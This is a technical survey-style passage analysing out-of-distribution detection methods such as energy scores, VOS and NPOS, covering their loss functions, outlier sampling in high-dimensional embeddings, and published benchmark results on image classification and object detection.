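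A common reply is that training lowers the energy of ID data anyway. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, make this argument for a closely related score. The loss raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the correct class usually dominates the sum. A short calculation supports them for points that the network already classifies correctly. If a small gradient step of size η acts directly on the logits, the energy changes by

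$$-\eta\left(P_y - \sum_{k} P_k^2\right)$$

where $P_y$ is the probability of the correct class. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.46. The energy falls by 0.14η if the first class is correct but rises by 0.36η if the third is.

A trained network classifies most of its training data correctly, so it is reasonable to expect lower energy on ID data. But the size of each training step depends on the class probabilities rather than on how common the input is, and the same weight updates may also lower the energy of inputs the network has never seen. Training therefore gives a reason to use energy as a score but does not establish the formula log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

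Li is also a co-author of the papers that introduced the energy score, VOS and NPOS, and Burapacheep and Li now state that energy computed from unconstrained logits does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood. Their remedy is to restrict the embedding. They scale every embedding z to length one, so that it lies on a sphere, and assume that each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped density on the sphere:

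$$p(z \mid k) = C\,e^{\kappa\,\mu_k\cdot z}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the central direction of class k, and κ determines how tightly the class is concentrated around it. Because all classes have the same κ, they also have the same constant C. If the classes are equally common, adding their densities gives

$$\log p(z) = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\kappa\,\mu_k\cdot z} + \text{constant}$$

The logits in this model are $\kappa\,\mu_k\cdot z$, so the right-hand side is the negative energy plus a constant. The formula that fails for an ordinary classifier holds here by construction.

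It holds only if the embeddings follow this distribution, but Burapacheep and Li train with a classification loss, which measures how well the model predicts the class at each z. The predictions could be exactly right while the embeddings as a whole had some other density on the sphere, so a low loss doesn't prove that the density model fits. The free shift in the logits is therefore settled only by an assumption about the data.

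The experimental evidence for the likelihood interpretation is mixed. The best value of 1/κ at test time roughly matched the value used in training, as the theory predicts. With ImageNet as ID data, the new score had an average FPR95 of 15.27% on three OOD test sets, compared with 38.39% for energy, but the two scores came from networks trained with different losses. ASH, a heuristic that modifies the activations of an ordinary classifier and has no likelihood interpretation, reached 19.52%, so most of the improvement over energy is possible without a density model.

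### Training the energy with two margins

Outliers can supply the constraint that the classification loss lacks. In their second method, Liu and colleagues fine-tune the classifier with an extra loss, which is

$$\left(\max(0,\,E - m_{\text{in}})\right)^2$$

for an ID input and

$$\left(\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}} - E)\right)^2$$

for an outlier. These are squared hinge losses: each is zero on the correct side of its margin and grows with the square of the distance on the other side. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were −23 for ID data and −5 for outliers. An ID image with an energy of −11.19 is 11.81 above its margin and has a loss of 139.5. An outlier at −7.11 is 2.11 below its margin and has a loss of 4.5.

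The network can meet these targets without changing its class predictions. Adding 17.98 to each of the logits 5, 1 and 0 lowers the energy from −5.02 to −23 and leaves every class probability unchanged. In practice, the two losses share network parameters and can interfere with each other, so Liu and colleagues multiplied the energy loss by only 0.1.

Like the logistic loss, the squared hinge estimates the density of the data relative to the outliers. Let P be the probability that a training point at a given place is data. Minimising the average of the two losses there gives

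$$E^* = P\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-P)\,m_{\text{out}}$$

With margins of −23 and −5, the best energy is −5 − 18P, so a point with P = 0.75 should have an energy of −18.5. Lower energy then always means higher P, and so higher p/q. For a perfectly trained network, the margins set only the scale of the energies, but a real network may train better with some margins than with others.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images and compared the result with outlier exposure on the same data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, average FPR95 was 3.32% for energy fine-tuning and 8.53% for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.55% and 58.10%. Classification error hardly changed, from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. Each fine-tuning result comes from one training run with a fixed random seed, so these figures don't show how much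 results vary between runs.

### Two versions of the logistic loss

VOS replaces the two hinge terms with the logistic loss, which has no margins. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loss but gives the branch a different input. In both methods the branch is a small neural network, φ. The table shows each term, where v is the embedding of a virtual outlier.

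| | VOS | NPOS |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the branch | The energy E, a single number | The whole embedding z |
| Loss for an ID point | $\log(1+e^{\varphi(E)})$ | $\log(1+e^{-\varphi(z)})$ |
| Loss for an outlier | $\log(1+e^{-\varphi(E)})$ | $\log(1+e^{\varphi(v)})$ |
| Score g | $-\varphi(E)$ | $\varphi(z)$ |
| Score used at test time | $1/(1+e^{\varphi(E)})$ | Largest softmax probability |

The signs of φ differ because high energy indicates an outlier in VOS, whereas a high branch output indicates ID data in NPOS. The losses are identical when written in terms of g. Both methods average the loss separately over data and outliers and then add the two averages, which gives data and outliers equal weight.

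Du and colleagues introduce their logistic loss as a smooth version of a simpler loss that counts errors. They write that ID data should have negative energy and outliers positive energy, but the error-counting formula printed just before the logistic loss has its inequalities reversed. It assigns a loss of 1 to outliers with E > 0 and to ID points with E ≤ 0. A detector that gave every ID point an energy of −5 and every outlier an energy of +5 would therefore separate them as intended and receive the worst possible loss. The correct formula assigns a loss of 1 to outliers with E ≤ 0 and to ID points with E > 0. The logistic loss has the correct signs.

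The threshold of zero also makes sense only with φ. Energy is positive only if the exponentials of the logits add up to less than 1, which requires every logit to be negative. Both example images from Liu and colleagues have clearly negative energies, so a threshold of zero on the raw energy would accept the house number along with the photograph. With φ, the branch can learn to put the boundary at −9, for instance.

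#### What each branch can express

For a fixed classifier, the VOS branch receives only the energy E. Its best score is the logarithm of the ratio between an energy value's density among the data and its density among the outliers. Estimating a ratio in one dimension is far easier than in 1,024, but the branch must give the same score to all embeddings with the same energy. For example, the logits 5, 1 and 0 have an energy of −5.02, and so do three equal logits of 3.93. The branch therefore cannot distinguish an input that the network assigns to one class with high probability from one for which it outputs equal probabilities for all three.

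The NPOS branch receives the embedding itself, so a sufficiently large φ can approximate any continuous score, including the best one for p and q. But it also has to learn the boundary in every dimension of the embedding from a limited number of outliers.

*Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) describes the same choice for text classifiers trained to distinguish real text from noise. One variant computes the energy with a separate linear layer on the encoded text, and another computes it from the class logits. The paper notes that the second may affect classification more, because the predictions come from the same logits. It also adjusts the energy for the known noise density q, which turns an estimate of p/q into an estimate of p.

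Joint training partly makes up for the narrow input in VOS, because the network can change its logits until data and outliers differ in energy. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, a library implementation partly copied from the code that Du and colleagues released, stores past embeddings as fixed numbers, draws outliers from Gaussians fitted to them, and passes the outliers through the last layer to get their logits. Gradients from the outliers therefore reach the last layer and the branch, but not the earlier layers that compute the embeddings, which learn only from the ID half of the loss.

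For the branch in their object detectors, Du and colleagues used a network with 512 hidden units. Such a network can make the score a nonlinear function of the energy, for example by accepting a middle range of energies and rejecting both extremes. The branch suggested in pytorch-ood is simpler: a single linear layer with two outputs, whose difference has the form a + bE. If b has the expected sign, this score ranks inputs exactly as the energy E does, so AUROC and FPR95 are the same with or without the branch. Any gain from training must then come from changes in the energies.

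The library also uses a different level ρ from the value of 1 implied by the published formula. It averages the loss over data and outliers together, so each point counts equally. By default it draws one outlier per class, so a batch of 128 images with ten classes has 10 outliers, which gives ρ = 10/128, or about 0.08. The difference matters little if the user chooses the threshold afterwards.

NPOS does not use φ at test time. Instead, Tao and colleagues score each input by its largest softmax probability, with logits based on the cosine similarity between the embedding and each class's prototype vector. The two-class branch can therefore help only by changing the embeddings during training. The level-set theorem applies to the branch's ideal output and does not determine which level set, if any, the softmax score gives.

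#### What the logistic loss adds to the energy

In VOS, adding a constant to every logit of an input leaves its classification loss unchanged but lowers its energy by the same amount, which generally changes the logistic loss. If the energy retains enough information about the embedding, the ideal value of −φ(E) is the optimal score, the logarithm of p/q plus a constant. The logistic loss constrains the energy only through φ, so it would be the same if the network doubled all its energies and φ halved its input. The optimal score also depends on q, so it ranks inputs by p alone only where q is roughly constant. The energy is therefore not a density, even after training with outliers. At best, VOS learns a log density ratio, computed from the energy, in the regions that its data and outliers cover.

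### How much does the choice of loss matter?

Du and colleagues compared their loss with three alternatives, using the same kind of virtual outliers each time. The first was the squared hinge loss. The second kept the logistic loss but changed the energy. In the full method, the energy of an object is

$$E = -\log\left(w_1 e^{f_1} + \dots + w_K e^{f_K}\right)$$

with a learned weight $w_k$ for each class. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the energy as adding 0.69 to that class's logit. Du and colleagues introduced the weights because some classes have many more training objects than others, and the learned weights did follow the class sizes. The alternative fixed them all at 1. The third alternative had no two-class branch and treated outliers as an extra class in the classifier.

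They ran the comparison on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, and on the Berkeley DeepDrive driving images, which have ten. The OOD objects came from MS-COCO, another photo collection. The table also includes their energy-score result for a detector trained without outliers. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the detector finds and labels known objects, so higher is better.

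| ID data and loss | FPR95 | AUROC | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PASCAL VOC** | | | |
| Energy score, no outliers | 56.89 | 83.69 | 48.7 |
| Squared hinge | 49.75 | 87.90 | 46.5 |
| Logistic, constant class weights | 51.59 | 88.64 | 48.9 |
| Extra class | 65.25 | 85.26 | 47.0 |
| Logistic, learned class weights (VOS) | 47.53 ± 2.9 | 88.70 ± 1.2 | 48.9 ± 0.2 |
| **Berkeley DeepDrive** | | | |
| Energy score, no outliers | 60.06 | 77.48 | 31.2 |
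| Squared hinge | 54.29 | 83.47 | 29.5 |
| Logistic, constant class weights | 49.25 | 85.35 | 30.9 |
| Extra class | 52.98 | 85.91 | 30.1 |
| Logistic, learned class weights (VOS) | 44.27 ± 2.0 | 86.87 ± 2.1 | 31.3 ± 0.0 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs, which Du and colleagues report only for the full method. If the alternatives vary about as much, the logistic loss has no clear advantage over the hinge on PASCAL VOC, where FPR95 differs by 2.2 points. On the driving data the gap is 10.0 points, five times the standard deviation. mAP differs more consistently, and is 2.4 and 1.8 points lower with the hinge, far more than the variation between runs. The hinge loss seems to have interfered more with the detector's original task, perhaps because it pushes energies towards fixed values.

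The learned class weights improved FPR95 by 4.1 and 5.0 points (1.4 and 2.5 standard deviations) but barely changed AUROC on PASCAL VOC, so the evidence that they help is moderate at best.

Treating outliers as an extra class gave the worst FPR95 on PASCAL VOC, even worse than using no outliers. On the driving data it did better than the hinge loss, and its AUROC was within one point of the full method's. Du and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the extra class making classification harder. In theory, an extra class and a two-class branch can give the same ranking, and they performed almost equally well in Bitterwolf and colleagues' image experiments. The large gap on PASCAL VOC is therefore more likely due to training or how the detector used the extra class than to a difference in what the losses estimate.

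The logistic loss still has a hyperparameter, although Du and colleagues describe it as having none. It removes the two margins, but the user must choose its weight β relative to the detector's other losses. They set β to 0.1 and added the loss only for the last third of training. In a separate test on PASCAL VOC, with noisy copies of the validation images as OOD data, raising β to 0.5 reduced mAP from 48.7 to 36.4 and increased FPR95 from 54.69% to 99.33%.

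### A two-class branch in medical imaging

Two-class branches remain in use. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) adds one to a model that classifies medical images in which some diseases are much rarer than others. The model has three classifiers that share one embedding. Each is adjusted to a different balance between common and rare classes and has an extra class for outliers. The two-class branch is a separate "outlier expert" that distinguishes only ID from OOD. It is a single linear layer with two outputs, and softmax cross-entropy on two outputs is equivalent to the logistic loss on their difference.

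This branch's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant, so its boundary is a plane. The branch is less flexible than the one in NPOS, but its outliers are real ImageNet photographs that, unlike virtual outliers, pass through the whole network. The earlier layers can therefore learn embeddings that a plane separates well. The final OOD score averages the branch's outlier probability and the mean probability that the three classifiers give to the extra class.

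Anudeep and Sundaresan also tested the system without the branch and with more elaborate versions of it. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

| Outlier branch | Retinal images | Skin lesions | Colorectal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.63 | 74.81 | 80.28 |
| Linear layer | 88.70 | 85.71 | 91.11 |
| Cosine similarity | 84.24 | 82.43 | 90.48 |
| Nonlinear von Mises–Fisher | 88.53 | 83.18 | 90.66 |

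The linear layer did best on all three datasets. Accuracy on the known diseases was also higher with it, for example 66.75% instead of 58.63% on retinal images. The branch is not used to choose the disease, so if the gain is not due to chance, it must come from changes to the shared embedding.

The full system's performance depended heavily on the kind of OOD input. For everyday photographs, which resemble its training outliers, AUROC was at least 99.86% on every dataset. For diseases or tissue types withheld from training, AUROC was 59.85% on retinal images, 54.04% on skin lesions and 69.18% on colorectal tissue.

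## How are outliers drawn from a Gaussian model of each class?

VOS fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class, draws many samples from it and uses the least likely ones as outliers. The classes have different means but share one covariance matrix, which amounts to assuming that every class has the same spread and shape. Tao and colleagues consider this Gaussian assumption strong and restrictive.

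### The sampling procedure

The method keeps a queue of recent embeddings for each class. Du and colleagues use 1,000 per class on PASCAL VOC and 300 on the Berkeley DeepDrive driving images, where some classes have few objects. Each training step with outliers then has four parts:

1. The embeddings of the current batch enter the queues of their classes, and the same number of old ones leave.
2. The method computes the mean of each queue and one covariance matrix for all of them.
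3. It draws 10,000 points from each class's Gaussian and keeps the one with the lowest density.
4. The last layer turns these outliers into logits, and the two-class loss compares their energies with those of the current batch.

If $z_i$ is an embedding with label $y_i$, $N_k$ is the number of queued embeddings in class k and N is the total, the second part computes

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

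Formally, an outlier is any draw whose density is below a threshold ε. Du and colleagues set ε indirectly, by choosing how many draws to keep. With 20 classes, they make 200,000 draws at each step and keep 20. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) presents the same sampling rule.

The outlier loss, which has a weight of 0.1, starts two thirds of the way through training because early embeddings do not separate the classes well enough to fit useful Gaussians. The PASCAL VOC detector trains for 18,000 steps and starts using outliers at step 12,000, which gives about 6,000 outliers per class. The code in pytorch-ood also waits until every queue is full. It adds 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which keeps the matrix invertible even if the embeddings do not vary in some direction.

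### Where the outliers lie

The density of a Gaussian depends only on the distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations. This is the Mahalanobis distance r:

$$r^2 = (v-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k)$$

The least likely draw is therefore the one with the largest r. In d dimensions, r² is the sum of d squared standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

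In two dimensions, the chance that a draw lies beyond a Mahalanobis distance r from the class mean is $e^{-r^2/2}$. Half of all draws lie beyond 1.18, and one in 10,000 lies beyond 4.29. The least likely of 10,000 draws is usually more than three times as far out as a typical draw, so outliers from many steps form a ring well outside the data.

In 1,024 dimensions, the size of the detector's embedding, r² averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of only about 45. Nearly every draw is therefore about 32 from the mean. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) cites this as the Gaussian annulus theorem: most of the mass lies close to a sphere of radius √d, although the density is highest at the centre. According to *SunBURST* (2026), the distance has a standard deviation of about 0.71 whatever the dimension. The shell of data stays equally thick as its radius grows,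 and even the rarest draws are only a little farther out than the rest:

| Dimensions | Median distance | Distance exceeded by 1 draw in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 4.29 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 3.06 | 5.96 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 9.97 | 12.70 | 1.27 |
| 1,024 | 31.99 | 34.66 | 1.08 |

Drawing more samples would hardly help VOS find points farther from the class mean. In 1,024 dimensions, it would need about a billion billion draws to find one 20% farther out than the median. This holds even if the embeddings vary mainly along a few directions, because the Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same variance.

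Du and colleagues plot the outliers of one class on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and conclude that the outliers lie in the "near-boundary region" of the class. The calculation supports this only for distance from the mean, since the outliers lie just outside the shell that contains the data. They are not near any particular embedding. As *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) explains, random vectors in high dimensions are nearly uncorrelated, so they are almost perpendicular. An outlier is a distance of about 47 from a typical embedding of its own class, and two embeddings of that class are about 45 apart.

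The outliers do not surround the data either. For any direction from the class mean, the closest of 6,000 random outliers is typically about 84 degrees away. In the two-dimensional toy problem, a few dozen outliers can surround the data. Some later methods set the distance directly instead of relying on rare draws. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* picks the distance from between two Mahalanobis quantiles, and Peng and colleagues sample from a low-likelihood ring on a sphere.

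#### What the two-class branch can detect

The VOS branch takes only the energy as input. The energy depends on the logits, and each logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. Keeping the least likely draw puts it about 8% farther from the class mean but leaves the direction random. Each logit therefore has the same mean for outliers as for ordinary draws, and a standard deviation only about 8% larger. If an ordinary logit has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the outlier's has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.17. The best possible detector based on that logit would have an AUROC of 52.5%, and the best one based on all 20 class logits would have an AUROC of about 64% for a single class.

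If the Gaussian model were exact, the two-class loss would therefore provide little training signal. VOS does improve detection, so the improvement probably depends on differences between real embeddings and the model. The fitted Gaussian matches only the embeddings' means and covariance, so the branch can use any other difference that affects the energy. For example, embeddings from a ReLU layer are never negative, but Gaussian draws can be.

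Estimation error adds a further difference. On the driving data, 524,800 separate entries of the covariance matrix are estimated from 3,000 queued embeddings. If the embeddings are Gaussian and we ignore the small constant on the diagonal, the queued embeddings are about 32 from their class means, measured with the fitted covariance. New embeddings from the same classes are about 39.5 away, because the covariance was fitted to the queued ones. New ID objects would therefore be less likely under the model than the virtual outliers, which are 34.7 away. With the 20,000 queued embeddings of PASCAL VOC, new embeddings are about 32.9 away, so the outliers are still farther out.

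#### Outliers that fit another class

Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) point out in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* that a draw that is unlikely for one class may be likely for another. They plotted the likelihoods of PASCAL VOC validation objects and virtual outliers, and found that the class Gaussians separated the two much less well than their own, more flexible density model. A poor Gaussian fit could also cause this weaker separation, since very few real objects would be as unlikely as the outliers under an exact model.

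They then tested a version of VOS that discards any outlier with a higher likelihood under another class than under its own. FPR95 fell from 48.22% to 45.59% on COCO and from 52.74% to 47.96% on OpenImages, while training time rose from 2.43 to 7.38 hours. The OpenImages gain may be smaller than it looks, because Du and colleagues had reported 48.33% for ordinary VOS with the same kind of network.

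### Results on object detection

Du and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector on PASCAL VOC (16,551 images) or the driving data (69,853 images). They ran it on COCO and OpenImages photographs chosen to contain none of the training classes, so every object it detected in them counts as OOD. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs. CSI is a contrastive method that trains the network to recognise rotated images.

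| Method | VOC, tested on COCO | VOC, tested on OpenImages | Driving, tested on COCO | Driving, tested on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.99 | 73.13 | 80.94 | 79.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.46 | 96.27 | 57.66 | 60.16 |
| Energy score | 56.89 | 58.69 | 60.06 | 54.97 |
| Outliers from a generative adversarial network | 60.93 | 59.97 | 57.03 | 50.61 |
| CSI | 59.91 | 57.41 | 47.10 | 37.06 |
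| VOS | 47.53 ± 2.9 | 51.33 ± 1.6 | 44.27 ± 2.0 | 35.54 ± 1.7 |

On PASCAL VOC, VOS is clearly ahead. Its 9.36-point lead over the energy score on COCO is the main result in the paper's abstract, although the conference listing by Du and colleagues gives 7.87. On the driving data, VOS leads CSI by only 2.8 and 1.5 points, similar to the variation between runs, but CSI is slightly less accurate on known objects, with an mAP of 30.6 against 31.3 for VOS. A newer backbone, RegNetX, lowered the FPR95 of VOS on the driving data to 36.61% and 27.24%, but the other methods were not run with it.

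The Mahalanobis score measures an object's distance from the nearest class mean, using the same kind of Gaussian model as VOS. On PASCAL VOC with COCO as the test, its AUROC was 59.25%, not far above chance, while VOS reached 88.70%, so the success of VOS there can't come from an accurate density model.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found people or parts of people in 106 of the test's OOD photographs and dining tables in 142, although Du and colleagues had checked the photographs by hand. Both are PASCAL VOC classes, so a detector that correctly finds a person in these photographs is marked wrong. On cleaned and enlarged test sets, VOS still had a higher AUROC than the energy score, by 2.9 to 6.8 points, and a lower FPR95 on three of the four sets.

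They also found that many images do not affect the scores, because the detector finds nothing in them. The VOS detector trained on driving images found nothing in 54% of the OpenImages photographs and 40% of the COCO ones. FPR95 does not count unknown objects that the detector overlooks, though overlooking one on a road can be as dangerous as mislabelling it.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that VOS does not aim to find unknown objects. They report that it increased the number of boxes detected on OOD images by 25% for the driving model. If the same increase holds for the COCO photographs, 100 boxes become 125, and the number that the detector accepts falls only from about 60 to 55. It would fall to 44 based on FPR95 alone, which doesn't account for the extra boxes.

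### Results on image classification

For classification, Du and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six OOD test sets, including textures, house numbers and scenes. The figures are in per cent:

| Method | WideResNet FPR95 | WideResNet AUROC | DenseNet FPR95 | DenseNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.05 | 90.90 | 48.73 | 92.46 |
| Energy score | 33.01 | 91.88 | 27.44 | 94.51 |
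| Gram matrices | 27.33 | 93.00 | 23.13 | 89.83 |
| VOS | 24.87 | 94.06 | 22.47 | 95.33 |

VOS had a lower FPR95 than the energy score on two networks, by 8.1 and 5.0 points, and classification accuracy hardly changed (94.68%, compared with 94.84% without outliers). But the Gram matrix method, which looks for unusual correlations between activations and uses no outliers, came within 2.5 points of VOS on one network and 0.7 on the other. Du and colleagues do not give standard deviations, so the 0.7-point lead may be due to chance.

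Virtual outliers perform far worse than real ones on this benchmark. Liu and colleagues' energy fine-tuning with real photographs reached an average FPR95 of 3.32%, compared with 24.87% for VOS.

In object detection the gap looks much smaller, with an AUROC of 90.18% for outlier exposure and 88.70% for VOS. Du and colleagues say that VOS "favorably matches" the real outliers, and the difference is only slightly larger than VOS's standard deviation of 1.2. But the two methods also used different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of real outliers. Du and colleagues do not report FPR95 for this comparison.

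### Which artificial outliers help?

Du and colleagues compared several other sources of outliers by training the PASCAL VOC detector with each and testing it on COCO. One was mixup, which blends two training images into one. Another was background proposals, which are image regions that the detector considers as possible objects and then classifies as background.

| Outliers | AUROC | mAP |
|---|---|---|
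| None (energy score) | 83.69 | 48.7 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 83.67 | 48.5 |
| Mixup, two settings | 61.23 and 63.99 | 44.3 and 46.9 |
| Embeddings with Gaussian noise added | 68.02 | 48.7 |
| Embeddings with trained noise added | 66.67 | 48.6 |
| All background proposals | 63.45 | 48.1 |
| Random background proposals | 66.03 | 48.5 |
| Proposals most likely to be background | 77.26 | 48.5 |
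| Plain Gaussian noise | 85.98 | 48.5 |
| VOS | 88.70 | 48.9 |

Only VOS and plain Gaussian noise did better than using no outliers. Most other sources of outliers made detection much worse. Du and colleagues attribute the failure of background proposals to their closeness to the in-distribution data, and the same explanation would fit embeddings with a little noise added. Training with a two-class loss on such outliers teaches the network to reject points that look like in-distribution data.

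Plain Gaussian noise, which requires no queue, class means or covariance matrix, improved on the energy score by 2.3 points, compared with 5.0 for VOS. The 2.7-point difference is about 2.3 of VOS's standard deviations. Fitting the outliers to the classes therefore probably helps, but a substantial part of the benefit doesn't require outliers close to the data.

The choice of layer also matters somewhat. When Du and colleagues generated outliers one layer earlier, FPR95 on COCO rose from 47.53% to 50.24% for PASCAL VOC and from 44.27% to 49.66% for the driving data.

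### How much tuning does VOS need?

Du and colleagues call their loss "completely hyperparameter-free", but besides the loss weight, VOS needs a queue size, a likelihood cut-off and a starting point. They varied each of the four settings in turn on PASCAL VOC, using validation images with speckle noise as OOD data:

| Setting | Values tested | Chosen | FPR95 range | AUROC range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
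| Draws kept per class | 1 to 10 | 1 | 54.69–76.25 | 74.33–83.41 |
| Queue size per class | 50 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 51.43–68.42 | 77.04–83.41 |
| Loss weight | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 54.69–99.33 | 57.46–83.41 |
| Starting step, of 18,000 | 2,000 to 16,000 | 12,000 | 49.55–61.47 | 78.55–83.41 |

The chosen value of each setting gave the highest AUROC, 83.41%. A poor choice of any one setting lowered AUROC by at least 4.9 points, about as much as VOS gained over the energy score on COCO. The loss weight has the narrowest safe range, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 reduced AUROC to 77.47%.

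Keeping the ten least likely draws instead of only the least likely one lowered AUROC by 9.1 points, a surprisingly large drop. Under the Gaussian model in 1,024 dimensions, the least likely draw is at a Mahalanobis distance of about 34.7 from the class mean, and the tenth least likely is at about 34.2. This 1.3% difference can hardly explain the drop. Keeping ten draws also gives the loss ten times as many outliers, which may matter more, and part of the drop may be chance. When between one and ten draws were kept, FPR95 varied from 57.57% to 74.03% with no steady trend.

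With a queue of 50 embeddings for each of 20 classes, there are only 1,000 embeddings in 1,024 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse unless the code adds something to its diagonal. AUROC was 77.04% with this queue size. Larger queues generally did better, although 400 embeddings per class did worse than 200.

Tuning on noisy copies of ID images requires no real OOD data, and Du and colleagues note that the noisy copies differ from their test sets. But in the instructions for their code, Du, Wang and colleagues describe the OpenImages photographs as the OOD data they used "for hyperparameter tuning". If that is accurate, the OpenImages results are not an independent test, and the COCO results are better evidence.

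## How are outliers made without assuming Gaussian classes?

NPOS replaces the class Gaussians of VOS with distances between neighbouring embeddings. It finds training embeddings that lie far from the rest of their class, adds random noise to them and keeps the results that land farthest out. Tao and colleagues present this as an efficient version of an exact procedure. The boundary from the exact procedure is a level set of the data density, but NPOS departs from that procedure at almost every step.

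### Cutting the data density at a level

The target is the lower level set, the region where the density p of the ID embeddings is at most β. (This β is a density, unrelated to the loss weight in VOS.) Tao and colleagues choose β so that 5% of the ID data fall in the region, which makes the false alarm rate 5%. If p is the standard normal density, β is 0.058 and the region is everything beyond ±1.96.

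They then cut the data density in two at β. The part below β, rescaled so that it integrates to one, becomes the outlier distribution. The part above β, also rescaled, becomes the ID distribution:

$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{0.05}\ \text{ where } p(z)\le\beta, \qquad p_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{p(z)}{0.95}\ \text{ where } p(z)>\beta$$

The two densities do not overlap, so a perfect classifier gives a probability of 1 where the data density is above β and 0 where it is below. Its boundary is exactly the β level set, whatever the weights of the two loss terms. This result is stronger than the general theorem, which yields a level set of p/q and so requires the user to account for q.

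Making the training data for the stronger result requires an estimate of p good enough to separate points with density above β from those below it. Anyone with such an estimate could threshold it directly and skip the classifier. The classifier can still be worth training because it is quick to evaluate and its loss can reshape the embeddings, but the level-set argument doesn't establish either benefit.

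To draw from q, Tao and colleagues use rejection sampling:

1. Pick a training embedding at random.
2. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate, which gives a candidate.
3. Keep the candidate if its estimated density is below β, and discard it otherwise.

The first two steps draw from a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on every training embedding and averages the bumps. This estimate can follow clusters of any shape, so the method need not assume Gaussian classes. The third step uses rejection sampling, which in general keeps a candidate with a probability that depends on the ratio of the wanted density to the density it was drawn from. Here that ratio is constant below β and zero above it, so the step keeps every candidate below β and rejects those above it.

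### What happens when the ID data include the tail

The loss that NPOS uses takes its ID points from the whole training set, including the 5% below β. The tail therefore supplies points to both classes. There q is 20 times p, so with equal weights the ideal output is

$$\frac{p}{p+20p} = \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.048$$

Above β there are no outliers, so the ideal output is 1. Any threshold between 0.048 and 1 still puts the boundary at β. With unequal weights, the default threshold of one half would also put it there, unless the ID term had more than about 95% of the total weight.

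With these outliers, the ideal output no longer ranks points by density. In the standard normal example, it is 0.048 at both 2 and 3, although the data are 12 times denser at 2. With the uniform outliers of the earlier example, the ideal scores at these points were −0.62 and −3.12. A user who decides after training to reject only the most unusual 1% of the data can't do so, because the ideal output is the same throughout the tail. Each training run with these outliers and the logistic loss can therefore estimate only one level set, as with the hinge loss. A real network would smooth the jump from 0.048 to 1 and might rank points near the boundary sensibly, but the derivation doesn't guarantee the order.

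### The shortcut

Tao and colleagues consider exact rejection sampling too expensive, because most candidates have a high density and the third step throws them away. NPOS instead starts from embeddings that already lie in sparse places. It scales the embeddings to length one and measures the distance from each to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance means that few other embeddings are nearby. Like VOS, NPOS keeps a queue of recent embeddings for each class, and it does the following for every class:

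1. It selects the m embeddings with the largest k-th-neighbour distances and calls them boundary embeddings.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to each boundary embedding many times, which gives a cloud of candidates around it.
3. From each cloud it keeps the candidate with the largest k-th-neighbour distance.

These steps don't use the level β. They depend instead on m, k, the noise variance and the number of candidates, and the settings are far from the 5% tail in the theory. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Tao and colleagues keep 600 embeddings per class and treat 200 of them, a third, as boundary embeddings. For ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, they treat 300 out of 1,000 as boundary embeddings when the network is trained from scratch.

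They also set k to 300 on the CIFAR datasets, half the size of the queue. The k-th-neighbour distance is then roughly the median distance to the rest of the class, so it reflects how far an embedding is from the bulk of the class more than the density around it. Suppose that 500 of the 600 queued car embeddings are ordinary cars and 100 form a tight cluster of vintage cars. With k = 10, the vintage cars would count as a dense region. With k = 300, the k-th neighbour of a vintage car is always an ordinary car, so all 100 vintage cars are likely to become boundary embeddings, and NPOS would make outliers around them.

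Keeping only the farthest candidate also changes the distribution of the outliers. In the standard normal example, the exact sampler draws from the tail without changing its shape, so half of its outliers lie between 1.96 and 2.24 from the centre. If the shortcut starts from a boundary point at 2, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and keeps the farthest of 1,000 candidates, the outlier is typically near 3.6, where the data are almost 90 times less dense than at 2. NPOS outliers therefore tend to lie outside the data, whereas in the theory they are among the rarest data. This may well be better for training, because the ID points and outliers overlap less, but the boundary falls wherever the two densities balance and no longer has a fixed relation to β.

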